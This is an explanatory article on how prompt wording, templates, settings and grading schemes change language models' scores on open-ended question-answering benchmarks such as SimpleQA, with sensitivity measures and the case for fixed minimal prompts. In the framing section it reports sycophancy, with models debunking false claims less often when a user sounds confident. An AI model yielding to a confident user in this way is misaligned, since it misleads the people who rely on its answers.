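# Prompt wording and measured performance in open-ended question answering: fixed minimal prompts, their rivals, and what makes results comparable and replicable

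## How an open-ended question is put to a model and scored

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time by predicting what should follow the text so far. Researchers and companies compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In a multiple-choice benchmark the model picks from listed options, but in open-ended question answering it writes its own answer, and the tester has to decide whether that answer is right. The score depends on the model's ability, the wording of the request, the settings the model runs under and the method of marking.

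### From question to answer

One question in the SimpleQA benchmark is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. The reference answer is Michio Sugeno. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), at the AI company OpenAI, introduced the benchmark in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*.

The tester first puts the question in a template, the fixed text that surrounds every question in the test. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, uses a minimal template: "Answer the question:", a blank line, then the question. The reference answer and links to supporting web pages are in the same data file as the question but are not sent to the model. *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's own run of a later version of the SimpleQA benchmark, adds a short instruction after each question. The instruction describes the task as a guessing game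 with no penalty for being wrong and ends "Give your single best guess."

Many models also accept a system message, which is text placed before the user's question to set the model's general behaviour. In *simple-evals*, the code library behind many of OpenAI's published scores, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 receive the system message "You are a helpful assistant." OpenAI's o-series models (such as o1 and o3) receive none because they do not support one. A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including any system message, so two models in the same table of results may have had slightly different prompts even though the question was identical.

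The model's settings also affect its answers. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, and so how much answers vary when a tester repeats a question. Another setting caps the length of the output, and some models have a third for how much they reason before answering. Testers who set nothing get the provider's defaults, and sometimes they can't change them. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation of a ready-made version of the test, notes that OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model does not let the tester set a temperature. An earlier version of the page reported that lowering the length cap to 2,048 tokens reduced the same model's accuracy, even though the questions have answers of two or three words. Presumably the model used up the allowance on reasoning before it answered.

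The model may answer with just the name, or with a paragraph about the prize that has the name somewhere in the middle. It may also name someone else, hedge between two people, or reply that it does not know.

### Marking a free answer

Multiple-choice tests largely avoid this variety because a tester can score them by fixed rules, which is called rule-based scoring. In one method, a short program finds the letter the model chose and compares it with the key. In another, the model doesn't need to write an answer. The tester reads the probability the model assigns to each listed option and counts the most probable one as its choice. This second method requires access to the probabilities, and that access is shrinking. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that, of four leading laboratories checked in July 2026,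 OpenAI was the only one whose newest models could still be measured this way.

Simple matching rules can reject correct free-form answers and accept wrong ones. A program that requires the exact string "Michio Sugeno" will reject "Prof. M. Sugeno", while one that accepts any text containing the name will pass "Michio Sugeno did not win it." Testers therefore often use a model grader, a second language model that compares the answer with the reference (a practice also called LLM-as-a-judge). Some combine rules with a model grader. The scorer in OpenJarvis' *simpleqa_judge* cleans up the text and tries an exact match, then calls a model grader only if the match fails. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one test in which a model judges the free-form answers but a numerical check can override its verdict.

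A model grader has its own prompt, usually much longer than the one for the model under test. Wei and colleagues give their grader the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and many marked examples, and ask for a single letter. They also tell the grader how to handle many borderline cases. It should ignore capitalization, word order and misspelt names. If the reference answer is 120,000, it should count "around 100k" as no attempt, since that answer neither confirms nor contradicts the figure. A simple rule often then extracts the verdict. In the standard grader from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, the grading model writes its verdict in a set format and a fixed text pattern is used to extract it.

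The choice of grader is therefore part of the test. To reproduce the published SimpleQA set-up, Inspect Evals specifies GPT-4o as the grader at a temperature of 0.5, and for the later version of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1. If the tester names no grader, the model under test grades its own answers. Graders also make mistakes, although Wei and colleagues disagreed with only two of the 300 grades they checked by hand.

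### SimpleQA, its grades and its scores

SimpleQA contains 4,326 short factual questions, each required to have one indisputable answer that will not change over time. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right; they had to ask "which city" or "which company". A second person answered every question independently, and the question stayed only if the two answers matched. The writers also looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one was wrong. From a further check of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the benchmark has problems, such as ambiguous questions or sources that disagree.

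Each answer receives one of three grades. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

- *Correct*: the answer fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. "Wout Weghorst" qualifies, with or without the minutes of the goals.
- *Incorrect*: the answer contradicts the reference, even with a hedge. Naming Weghorst and adding that Virgil van Dijk perhaps scored too is incorrect.
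- *Not attempted*: the answer does not fully give the reference answer but contradicts nothing. "I don't know" falls here, as does advice to look it up online.

Write *c*, *i* and *n* for the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted answers. Two accuracy measures follow. "Overall correct" is *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*), the share of all questions the model got right. "Correct given attempted" is *c* / (*c* + *i*), the share it got right among those it tried. The F-score is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

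F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

The formula gives a little credit for declining to answer, because a wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as a refusal. A guess still raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the F-score the model would have without it. Wei and colleagues point out that a model always gains by guessing when it has a better than even chance of being right, but a model with a score of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. A prompt that encourages guessing can therefore raise the score of a model whose knowledge has not changed.

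Wei and colleagues also describe a measure without this loophole, in which a correct answer earns one point, a non-attempt earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *p* points. The difficulty is choosing *p*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones on a different set of factual questions, which amounts to using the simplest value, *p* = 1.

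The original results, from 2024, are history now, but they show how the grades interact. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 9.4 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 |

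GPT-4o's share of questions answered correctly was over nine percentage points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but its F-score was only about three points higher. Claude declined roughly a third of the questions and was right more often on those it tried. Which model looks better, and by how much, depends partly on how the scoring treats declined questions.

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded), rebalanced the topics and dropped questions on which sources conflict. They kept the three grades and the F-score but rewrote parts of the grader's prompt. Numerical reference answers now come with an acceptable range, and a list of several guesses without a commitment to one now counts as not attempted instead of incorrect.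 They ran the models without web search, because with search the scores come close to perfect and the test no longer measures what the model has retained.

The best F-score in that first round was 55.6, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By December of that year, Google DeepMind (2025) had reported 72.1% overall correct for Gemini 3 Pro. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to one of Anthropic's system cards, gives 70.2% for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. Both of these later models now have successors.

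Scores from different testers may not be comparable even when the benchmark has the same name. Epoch AI reports the share of correct answers instead of the F-score. It added its guessing instruction on August 27, 2026, and retired the scores it had measured without that instruction. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time.

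### Kinds of model, and the prompts that suited them

Many prompting habits date from an earlier kind of model. The first stage of training, pretraining, produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the Rosenblatt question, a base model might supply the name, but it might as easily write another quiz question, since many web pages list quiz questions one after another. Testers addressed this with few-shot prompts, which place several example questions with their answers before the real question. The most likely continuation is then a short answer in the same form, which is also easy to score by rule. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples.

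Developers now train most models further between pretraining and release. Anthropic, for instance, describes using post-training and fine-tuning to turn its pretrained model into an assistant. An instruction-tuned model like this responds to a plain request, so it has much less need for examples showing that an answer should come next. OpenAI describes few-shot prompts and role-playing prompts, such as "You are an expert software programmer", as carryovers from testing base models and models that followed instructions poorly. Its own library mostly uses zero-shot prompts with a simple instruction and has the model write out its reasoning before the answer.

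Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. The amount of reasoning is often adjustable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), for example, lists "thinking levels" that trade quality against cost and speed. More reasoning may do little to improve scores on SimpleQA. In OpenAI's results, o3 scored 49.4 at its low setting and 48.6 at its high one, while on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 78.6 to 83.4. Reasoning may also affect whether a model answers at all. The o1 models declined more often than the GPT-4o models, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that they may use their reasoning to recognise when they do not know the answer.

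### What testers want from a score

Results are comparable when differences between scores reflect the models rather than the testing method. They are replicable when others who follow the published method get the same result within its stated error. Even small gaps in a published method make replication harder. For example, the original SimpleQA Verified paper gave no length cap, so Inspect Evals had to choose one when it repeated the test on GPT-5 nano. It got 10.8% overall correct, compared with 10.2% in the paper.

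Evaluators prompt models with open-ended questions in one of three ways. Some give every model the same minimal prompt, meaning the question alone or with one plain instruction, and keep the default settings. Others ask each model every question in many wordings and report the average or spread of the scores. A third group uses elicitation, searching separately for the prompt and settings that produce each model's best performance.

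## How wording changes an open-ended answer, and how the change is measured

The more a change of wording can alter a model's answers, the more the choice among these three practices matters. Some edits preserve the question's meaning, but others change it, and a tester who doesn't notice will wrongly attribute the difference in answers to the model.

### Why an edit can change the answer

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on:

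P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The prompt appears in every term, so a synonym, a stray comma or a new system message can shift every probability.

Whether an edit to the prompt changes the answer depends mostly on how close the probabilities of the leading first tokens were. Suppose that, for the question about the Rosenblatt Award, a model assigns a probability of 41% to "Michio" as its first token and 39% to the start of a wrong name. At temperature zero it writes the most probable token and gets the question right. An edit that raises the odds of the wrong name relative to the right one by a tenth reverses their order. If the probabilities were 95% and 2%, the odds would have to rise more than 47-fold. At higher temperatures, the edit changes how often each name comes up. Because the rest of the answer depends on the first token, a small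 change in the first token's probabilities can lead the model to name a different person or to answer "I don't know".

*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the pattern one would expect from this reasoning. It tested three open models on multiple-choice questions, using twelve templates, and recorded the probability of the option each model favoured. The models were most confident on the questions where changing the template had the least effect on whether they answered correctly. This is a correlation, and it comes from a test with listed options, but the reasoning above does not depend on a list.

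Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside the model. A model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and transforms that list layer by layer until the last layer yields the next-token probabilities. Write *h*₀ and *h*₁ for the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and *g* for the gradient, which describes how steeply the log probability of the correct answer changes as the hidden state moves. For small differences, a first-order Taylor expansion and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality together give an approximate ceiling:

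|change in log probability| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

If the layers brought prompts with the same meaning closer together, the distance on the right would shrink towards zero and the answer could hardly change. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained did something like this with pictures of the same class through most of its layers. In the language model Llama 3.2 3B, the distance instead grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones.

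An upper bound limits how large the change can be but doesn't show that a change occurs, and the approximation behind this one is suited to smaller distances than those measured here. Liu and Chu therefore also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer. Prompt sensitivity fell, as expected if wording affects the answer through that distance. The largest model they tested had four billion parameters, so it is unclear how well their explanation fits today's leading models.

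Prompt edits fall into four kinds: changes to typing or layout, true paraphrases, instructions that change the task, and changes of framing. A typing error or a true paraphrase doesn't change the right answer, so any change in score shows a weakness in the model. A new instruction or framing can change what counts as a good answer, and then part of the change in score comes from the model doing what the tester asked.

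### Typing and layout

Typing and layout changes include differences in spelling, spacing, capitals, punctuation and how a template separates the instruction from the question. Liu and Chu generated typing and layout errors by rule, such as replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and had a GPT-5.4 model write paraphrases that replaced one to three words. On Alpaca, a collection of open-ended instructions, typos changed the hidden state of the model Qwen1.5-4B the most, followed by spacing and punctuation errors, and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to typos breaking familiar words into different tokens, while paraphrases leave most tokens unchanged.

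Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, ranked the effects of prompt changes differently on the same collection. Their index measures how much the probability of a model's answer shifts when the prompt changes. Paraphrases had the largest effect in six of the eight open models they tested, all with seven or eight billion parameters. For the chat version of Llama 2, the index was 0.66 for paraphrases, 0.25 for spelling errors and 0.16 for template changes. The two results may not conflict, since Liu and Chu used very light paraphrases and measured distances between hidden states rather than changes in probability.

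Chatterjee and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, the template mattered most in all eight models. The same Llama 2 model scored 0.81 for template changes and 0.14 for paraphrases. Presumably, changing the template has a larger effect when the template also has to lay out the options and say how to pick one. The large layout effects found in multiple-choice tests are therefore a poor guide to open-ended tests, where the wording of the question seems to matter more than the layout.

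### True paraphrase

A true paraphrase asks for exactly the same thing in other words, and is harder to write than it seems. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) used 11,469 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, wrote nine rewordings of each question, and both models answered all 114,690 prompts, originals and rewordings.

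One of their examples is flawed because the rewording changes the question. The original asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet (Khartoum). The variant asks at which "geographical location" they meet, so "Sudan's confluence" is a fair if unhelpful reply. SimpleQA's writers had to specify "which city" for this reason. In a cleaner example, LLaMA 3.1 correctly named Wayne Knight as the actor who played Newman in *Seinfeld*, but when asked for the actor's name in slightly different words, it described him as a Seinfeld co-star instead.

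The number of wordings a model could answer ranged from one in ten to all ten, depending on the question. A model that got the original right usually got many of the variants right too, but one that failed on the original most often answered only one of the ten wordings. Variants closer to the original did better, and Razavi and colleagues suspect that the original questions were in the models' training data. They also tried to predict which wordings would succeed. Asking LLaMA whether it could answer a given prompt was useless on the TriviaQA questions, because it answered yes almost every time and was right less than half the time.

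*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took more care to preserve meaning. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original. A model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and a separate program checked that each version implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this procedure 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Thirteen models answered the questions at settings meant to remove randomness, so that differences would come from the wording. The benchmarks included SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

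| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% |

Average scores barely change, but only because gains and losses cancel out. For example, suppose each SimpleQA question is assigned the most common grade GPT-4.1 receives across the wordings. Of the questions it got right in the original wording, 11.3% are no longer right, which lowers the score by 4.3 percentage points. Of those it did not get right, 7.2% now are, which raises the score by 4.4 points. The net change is 0.1 points, although about one question in eleven has switched between right and not right.

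On TruthfulQA, reasoning before answering narrowed the gap between Qwen3 32B's average score and the share of questions it answered correctly under every wording. But on SimpleQA, the share of questions on which its most common grade differed from the original grade rose from 15.0% to 20.5% when it reasoned. Reasoning can make a calculation more consistent or expose a misconception, but it may not help much in recalling a partly remembered name.

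Requiring a model to be right on every wording is a strict standard, and some of the failures may come from faulty paraphrases. If each of a question's eight paraphrases has a 3% chance of being faulty, about 22% of questions would have at least one bad version (1 − 0.97⁸). Faghih and colleagues checked for this on a set of maths problems by requiring a second, stronger model to approve each paraphrase. The overall pattern held, but the rate at which GPT-4.1's grade on the original wording differed from its most common grade fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1 mini's rate halved. Bad paraphrasing may therefore explain a fair part of the apparent instability of strong models on those problems.

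Swapping the order of two names avoids the problem, because it cannot change what the question means. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, in both orders. They also asked for the two lengths separately, to see which figures the models could recall. They balanced the questions so that order varied independently of how famous each item was and of whether the model could recall the figures. Order influenced answers more than any other surface cue in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position that model tended to choose. The largest models, with 32 billion parameters, relied more on the figures they could recall, and having models reason in writing first helped at every size.

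### Instructions that change the task

Adding "answer briefly", "give your best guess" or "say so if you do not know" to a prompt changes which answer is best, so a model that follows the instruction well should answer differently.

The Phare benchmark (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of how asking for brevity affects a model's answers. The researchers wrote questions in English, French and Spanish from reliable sources and also from satirical sites and forums. One question, based on satire, asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. There was no such plan, but a model can easily name a country. Each of 17 models answered under neutral system messages and under ones that asked for short answers, with several versions of each so that no single phrasing would decide the result.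 Three other models judged the answers by majority vote. Asking for brevity made a statistically significant difference in 11 of the 17 models, with drops of up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves no room to explain what is wrong with the question. That seems right, since explaining the satire takes more words than naming a country.

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested GPT-3 with a "helpful" prompt, which told it to avoid common myths and to decline unless certain, and a "harmful" prompt, which encouraged misconceptions. With the helpful prompt, the largest GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions, the best result of any model tested. It did worse with the harmful prompt. TruthfulQA counts a refusal as truthful, so the helpful prompt could raise the score by making the model decline more often, even if it gave no more correct answers.

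On SimpleQA, an instruction to guess can raise one score and lower another. If Wei and colleagues had told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guess, and it had been right on a tenth of the questions it had skipped, its share of correct answers would have risen by 3.5 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 31.5.

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
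|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Told to guess (hypothetical) | 32.4 | 67.6 | 0.0 | 32.4 | −35.2 |

The model does better on share correct, somewhat worse on F-score, and far worse if each wrong answer loses a point. The F-score would have stayed the same if about 17.5% of the guesses had been right, which is half the original F-score, as the rule for guessing predicts.

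Something similar happened when Faghih and colleagues told models to write several paraphrases of each SimpleQA question before answering it, hoping to bring out knowledge that a single wording had missed. GPT-3.5's share of skipped questions fell from 51.3% to 19.4%, while its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. That is a net gain of about one correct answer for every ten extra attempts. Because the model's score was so low to begin with, this was enough to raise its F-score, which works out to 13.6, up from 12.4. Faghih and colleagues treat the extra correct answers as recovered knowledge, but more willingness to guess would produce the same figures. Under the same instruction, GPT-4o skipped more questions and got fewer right.

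The prompt for that experiment also told the model twice to say so if it did not know the answer. A similar line in their other prompts might explain why GPT-4o declined to answer 55.8% of SimpleQA questions in the original wording in their main results, but only 1.0% in Wei and colleagues' results. The model versions, graders and sample of questions may also have differed. The gap is many times larger than any change the paraphrases made to GPT-4o's score, and it makes the two sets of results impossible to compare.

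### Framing

Framing changes what the prompt implies about the world or the person asking, without changing the instruction. Le Jeune and colleagues tested tone by giving models false or controversial claims to debunk. The prompts sounded unsure ("Could it be true that…"), confident ("Many people seem to agree that…") or very confident ("I firmly believe that…"). Confidence made a significant difference in 10 of the 17 models and lowered their success at debunking by up to 15%. The facts were the same each time, so a model that agrees more readily with a confident user is making a mistake, usually called sycophancy.

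A false presupposition, like the one in the question about French institutions, is harder for a tester to handle because the best reply is to reject the question, and a grading scheme designed for names may have no category for that. Benchmarks such as SimpleQA avoid this problem by including only questions that have an answer. A careless paraphrase can reintroduce it by adding an assumption absent from the original.

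### Whether people are as sensitive

If people also change their answers when the wording changes, the wording may have changed the task. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave the same sets of instructions to five open models and to paid annotators, for rating how offensive a text was and for labelling its emotion. The annotators worked from five versions of the instructions for each task, and each person saw only one version. The researchers compared the distribution of answers under each variant with the distribution under the basic version, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

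The average divergence was 0.33 for people and 0.22 for the models. But only ten people labelled each text under each version, while each model gave 100 answers, and small samples differ from one another even when nothing has changed. The variation in divergence between edits is more informative, with a standard deviation of 0.04 for people and 0.16 for models. New sets of labels shifted the answers of both groups. Typing errors and a reversed list of labels affected people less than models, whereas a request to be careful affected people much more.

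Wording affects people too, but they seem better at ignoring edits that carry no meaning. In these tasks, people made judgements by choosing from listed labels. Their answers would probably vary even less on a factual question with one indisputable answer.

### Measures of sensitivity

Suppose a tester asks every question with several templates and marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is not. The simplest measures use only the total score for each template. The *range* is the highest score minus the lowest. FormatSpread, a method for testing layouts, reports a range of this kind. The range tends to grow as the tester tries more templates, because each new one may set a new highest or lowest score. The *standard deviation across templates* measures how far scores typically lie from their average and is less affected by one bad template.

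When the aim is to rank models, the order may matter more than the scores. The *Spearman rank correlation* compares the order of *m* models under two wordings. With *d* for the difference between a model's two ranks, and no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

A rank correlation (ρ) of 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates, and −1 means the order is reversed. If three models score 80, 70 and 60 with one template and 60, 50 and 40 with another, every score drops by 20 points but ρ is still 1. If they score 71, 70 and 69 with the first template and 69, 70 and 71 with the second, no score changes by more than two points but ρ is −1.

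Other measures compare results question by question. The *share of questions that flip* is the fraction that a model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. The tester has to decide whether to also count a change from a wrong answer to "I don't know", which leaves accuracy unchanged but alters the F-score.

Zhuo and colleagues' PromptSensiScore, the score ProSA uses, looks at pairs of wordings. For one question with *n* wordings, where Y(*p*ᵢ) is the mark under wording *p*ᵢ:

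S = Σ |Y(*p*ᵢ) − Y(*p*ⱼ)| / (number of pairs)

The sum runs over all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the final score is the average of S over all questions. With right-or-wrong marks, S is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get different marks. If a model fails on one of twelve templates, the marks differ in 11 of the 66 pairs and S is 0.17. Zhuo and colleagues regard an average below 0.1 as robust. A model with higher scores can still be more sensitive to wording. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4o averaged 79.8% with a sensitivity of 0.15, while Llama 3 70B averaged 70.8% with a sensitivity of 0.07.

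A further approach splits the variance of all the marks into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + mean variance within a question across wordings

The variance between questions arises because some questions are harder than others, and the variance within questions arises because the same question can get different marks when it is reworded. For right-or-wrong marks, multiplying the variance within questions by 2*n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of wordings, gives ProSA's PromptSensiScore. Liu and Chu applied a similar split to the raw scores that models assign to the next token. The template accounted for more of the variation than the question did in all but two of the models they tested, both small versions of GPT-2.

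POSIX, the index from Chatterjee and colleagues, ignores whether answers are right. The tester collects the model's answer *y*ⱼ to each of *N* wordings *x*ⱼ, then computes how probable that answer would have been under every other wording:

ψ = (1 / *N*(*N* − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) |log (P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) / P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ))|

Dividing by *L*ⱼ, the length of the answer in tokens, keeps long answers from dominating. POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions. It rises when the answers are more varied, more evenly spread among the alternatives, or more different in meaning, and when the model's confidence in the same answer varies more. Computing it requires access to the model's probabilities.

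### How the measures can disagree

A test of four questions and three templates is enough to separate these measures.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Template B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Template C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

Every template gives the same accuracy, so the range and standard deviation across templates are both zero. But the model answers only question 1 correctly under every template, and the other three questions flip between right and wrong. For each question that flips, the results differ for two of the three pairs of templates. For question 1, no pairs differ, so ProSA's score averages 0.5 over the four questions, five times the threshold for robustness. The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance within each question that flips is ⅔ × ⅓ = 0.222, and within question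 1 it is zero, so the average within-question variance is 0.167, about 89% of the total.

Any gap in accuracy between two templates comes from questions answered correctly under one and incorrectly under the other, so the range cannot exceed the share of questions that flip. A wide range therefore proves instability, but individual answers can still be unstable when the range is narrow.

POSIX can also differ from ProSA's score. If a model names a different wrong person under each wording, ProSA's score is zero because the marks never change, while POSIX will usually be high. If a model gives the same correct one-token answer to two wordings, with a probability of 90% under one and 50% under the other, ProSA's score is again zero, but ψ is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. Under the second wording, the correct answer is much closer to a tie with another answer.

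A model can show low sensitivity to wording even if it rarely answers the question. In Faghih and colleagues' SimpleQA results, Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer 97% of questions and was among the steadiest models, with a most common grade that differed from the original one on only 1.8% of questions.

The range and the rank correlation are the most useful measures for comparing models, since flips that cancel out do not change the ranking. Someone who will ask a question once, in their own words, has more reason to care about the flips. With a single run per wording, none of the measures based on marks can separate the effect of wording from random variation, because at any temperature above zero a model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. The tester also has to run each wording more than once, as researchers at the Wharton School did, and subtract the variation that appears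 when the prompt is unchanged.

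## The case for one short fixed prompt

Measuring how sensitive a model is to wording takes many prompts and repeated runs. Evaluators who mainly want to compare models often avoid this work by giving every model the same short prompt and publishing it with the scores. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how similarly the prompt affects each model.

### How supporters put it

OpenAI explains in the notes to its simple-evals library that scores are sensitive to the prompt, and that recent papers and libraries word the same tests in noticeably different ways. It chose simple instructions, such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem", because it believes they better reflect how models perform in realistic use. It regards example questions and role-play as left over from older models. In at least one exception, the library's prompts for the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP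 include three examples.

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, is a widely used library that leaves the choice of benchmark to the user but supplies a default prompt for each one. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, list where its developers look for that default, in order:

1. a procedure that people who train language models widely agree on;
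2. a clear official implementation of the benchmark;
3. a procedure that people who evaluate models widely agree on;
4. the developers' own preference among the common versions, looking first at those in papers by model trainers.

Trainers get priority for practical reasons. Biderman and colleagues found them harder to influence than evaluators, and many users follow their practices. Some trainers never release the model they tested, so anyone comparing against their scores has to copy their method. Trainers also tend to learn first which methods suit new models. These reasons support a shared default prompt, whether short or long.

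*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) went further and fixed every detail of ten multiple-choice tests for base models, because scores reported for the same test had come from different methods. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, two sources gave Llama 3 8B scores of 60.2% and 78.6%, though both used 25 examples in the prompt. An OLMES prompt puts "Question:" before most questions and "Answer:" after them, and includes the same five hand-picked examples for every model. It has almost no other instructions, partly to avoid another source of variation. The examples make it longer than a minimal prompt, but base models need them more than chat models do.

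Several evaluators in 2026 say they keep prompts minimal. Artificial Analysis publishes its templates and says it tests all models under identical conditions, with clear instructions and no examples. Its tests of agents, which work through long tasks with tools, need far longer prompts. Epoch AI leaves the system message empty. On several science and maths tests, it asks models to reason before answering but shows them no examples. *HalluScore* (2026), an open-ended test in Arabic, gives every model the same request for a realistic, brief answer without extra detail. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes its goal as "controlled comparability, not prompt optimization". Its researchers kept their prompts minimal and uniform, but ran three versions because they did not assume that one would suit every model.

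### The argument in four premises

The case for this practice has four premises:

- If two models receive the same prompt, a difference between prompts cannot explain the difference between their scores.
- A short prompt involves few choices, so the tester has little room to favour a model.
- People mostly type plain questions, so a plain prompt measures the performance they will get.
- One short prompt is cheap to run and easy to publish in full.

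A long prompt can satisfy the first premise just as well, so the case for a short prompt has to rest on the others. *SAGE-QA* (2026), which tests whether models can answer questions from a given passage, used one shared prompt for its main comparison of models without extra training. The researchers chose a prompt produced by an optimiser called GEPA, after a pilot that compared three human-written prompts with several produced by optimisation software. That prompt may still favour whichever models most resemble those in the pilot.

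### What a shared prompt cancels

Write the score of model *m* with prompt *p* as a sum of four parts:

score(*m*, *p*) = M(*m*) + P(*p*) + I(*m*, *p*) + *e*

M(*m*) is the model's average score over a set of reasonable prompts. P(*p*) is how much the prompt raises or lowers scores for models in general. I(*m*, *p*) is the model-prompt interaction, or how much more the prompt helps or hurts this model than it does the others. The noise, *e*, comes from the choice of questions and from chance in the model's output. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a similar statistical model that also has terms for the question and the temperature.

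Suppose a tester gives model A prompt *p* and model B prompt *q*. The gap between their scores is:

score(A, *p*) − score(B, *q*) = [M(A) − M(B)] + [P(*p*) − P(*q*)] + [I(A, *p*) − I(B, *q*)] + noise

If both models get prompt *p*, the prompt effects cancel:

score(A, *p*) − score(B, *p*) = [M(A) − M(B)] + [I(A, *p*) − I(B, *p*)] + noise

The interaction remains and may be the larger of the two. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models on ARC-Challenge without examples, in two formats. In the cloze format, the model sees only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities of the possible answers. In the lettered format, the model also sees the options, labelled A to D, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters.

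| Model | Cloze | Lettered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 61.25% |
| Falcon 7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 33.05% |
| Average | 45.15% | 49.15% | 47.15% |

Switching from the cloze to the lettered format raises the average score of these two models by four points. Using the same format for both removes only that difference. The gap between the models still depends on the format chosen. Mistral leads Falcon by 28.2 points on average, but the interaction between model and format lowers that lead by 18.3 points in the cloze format, to 9.9, and raises it by the same amount in the lettered format, to 46.5. The margin of error on each score is only about three points.

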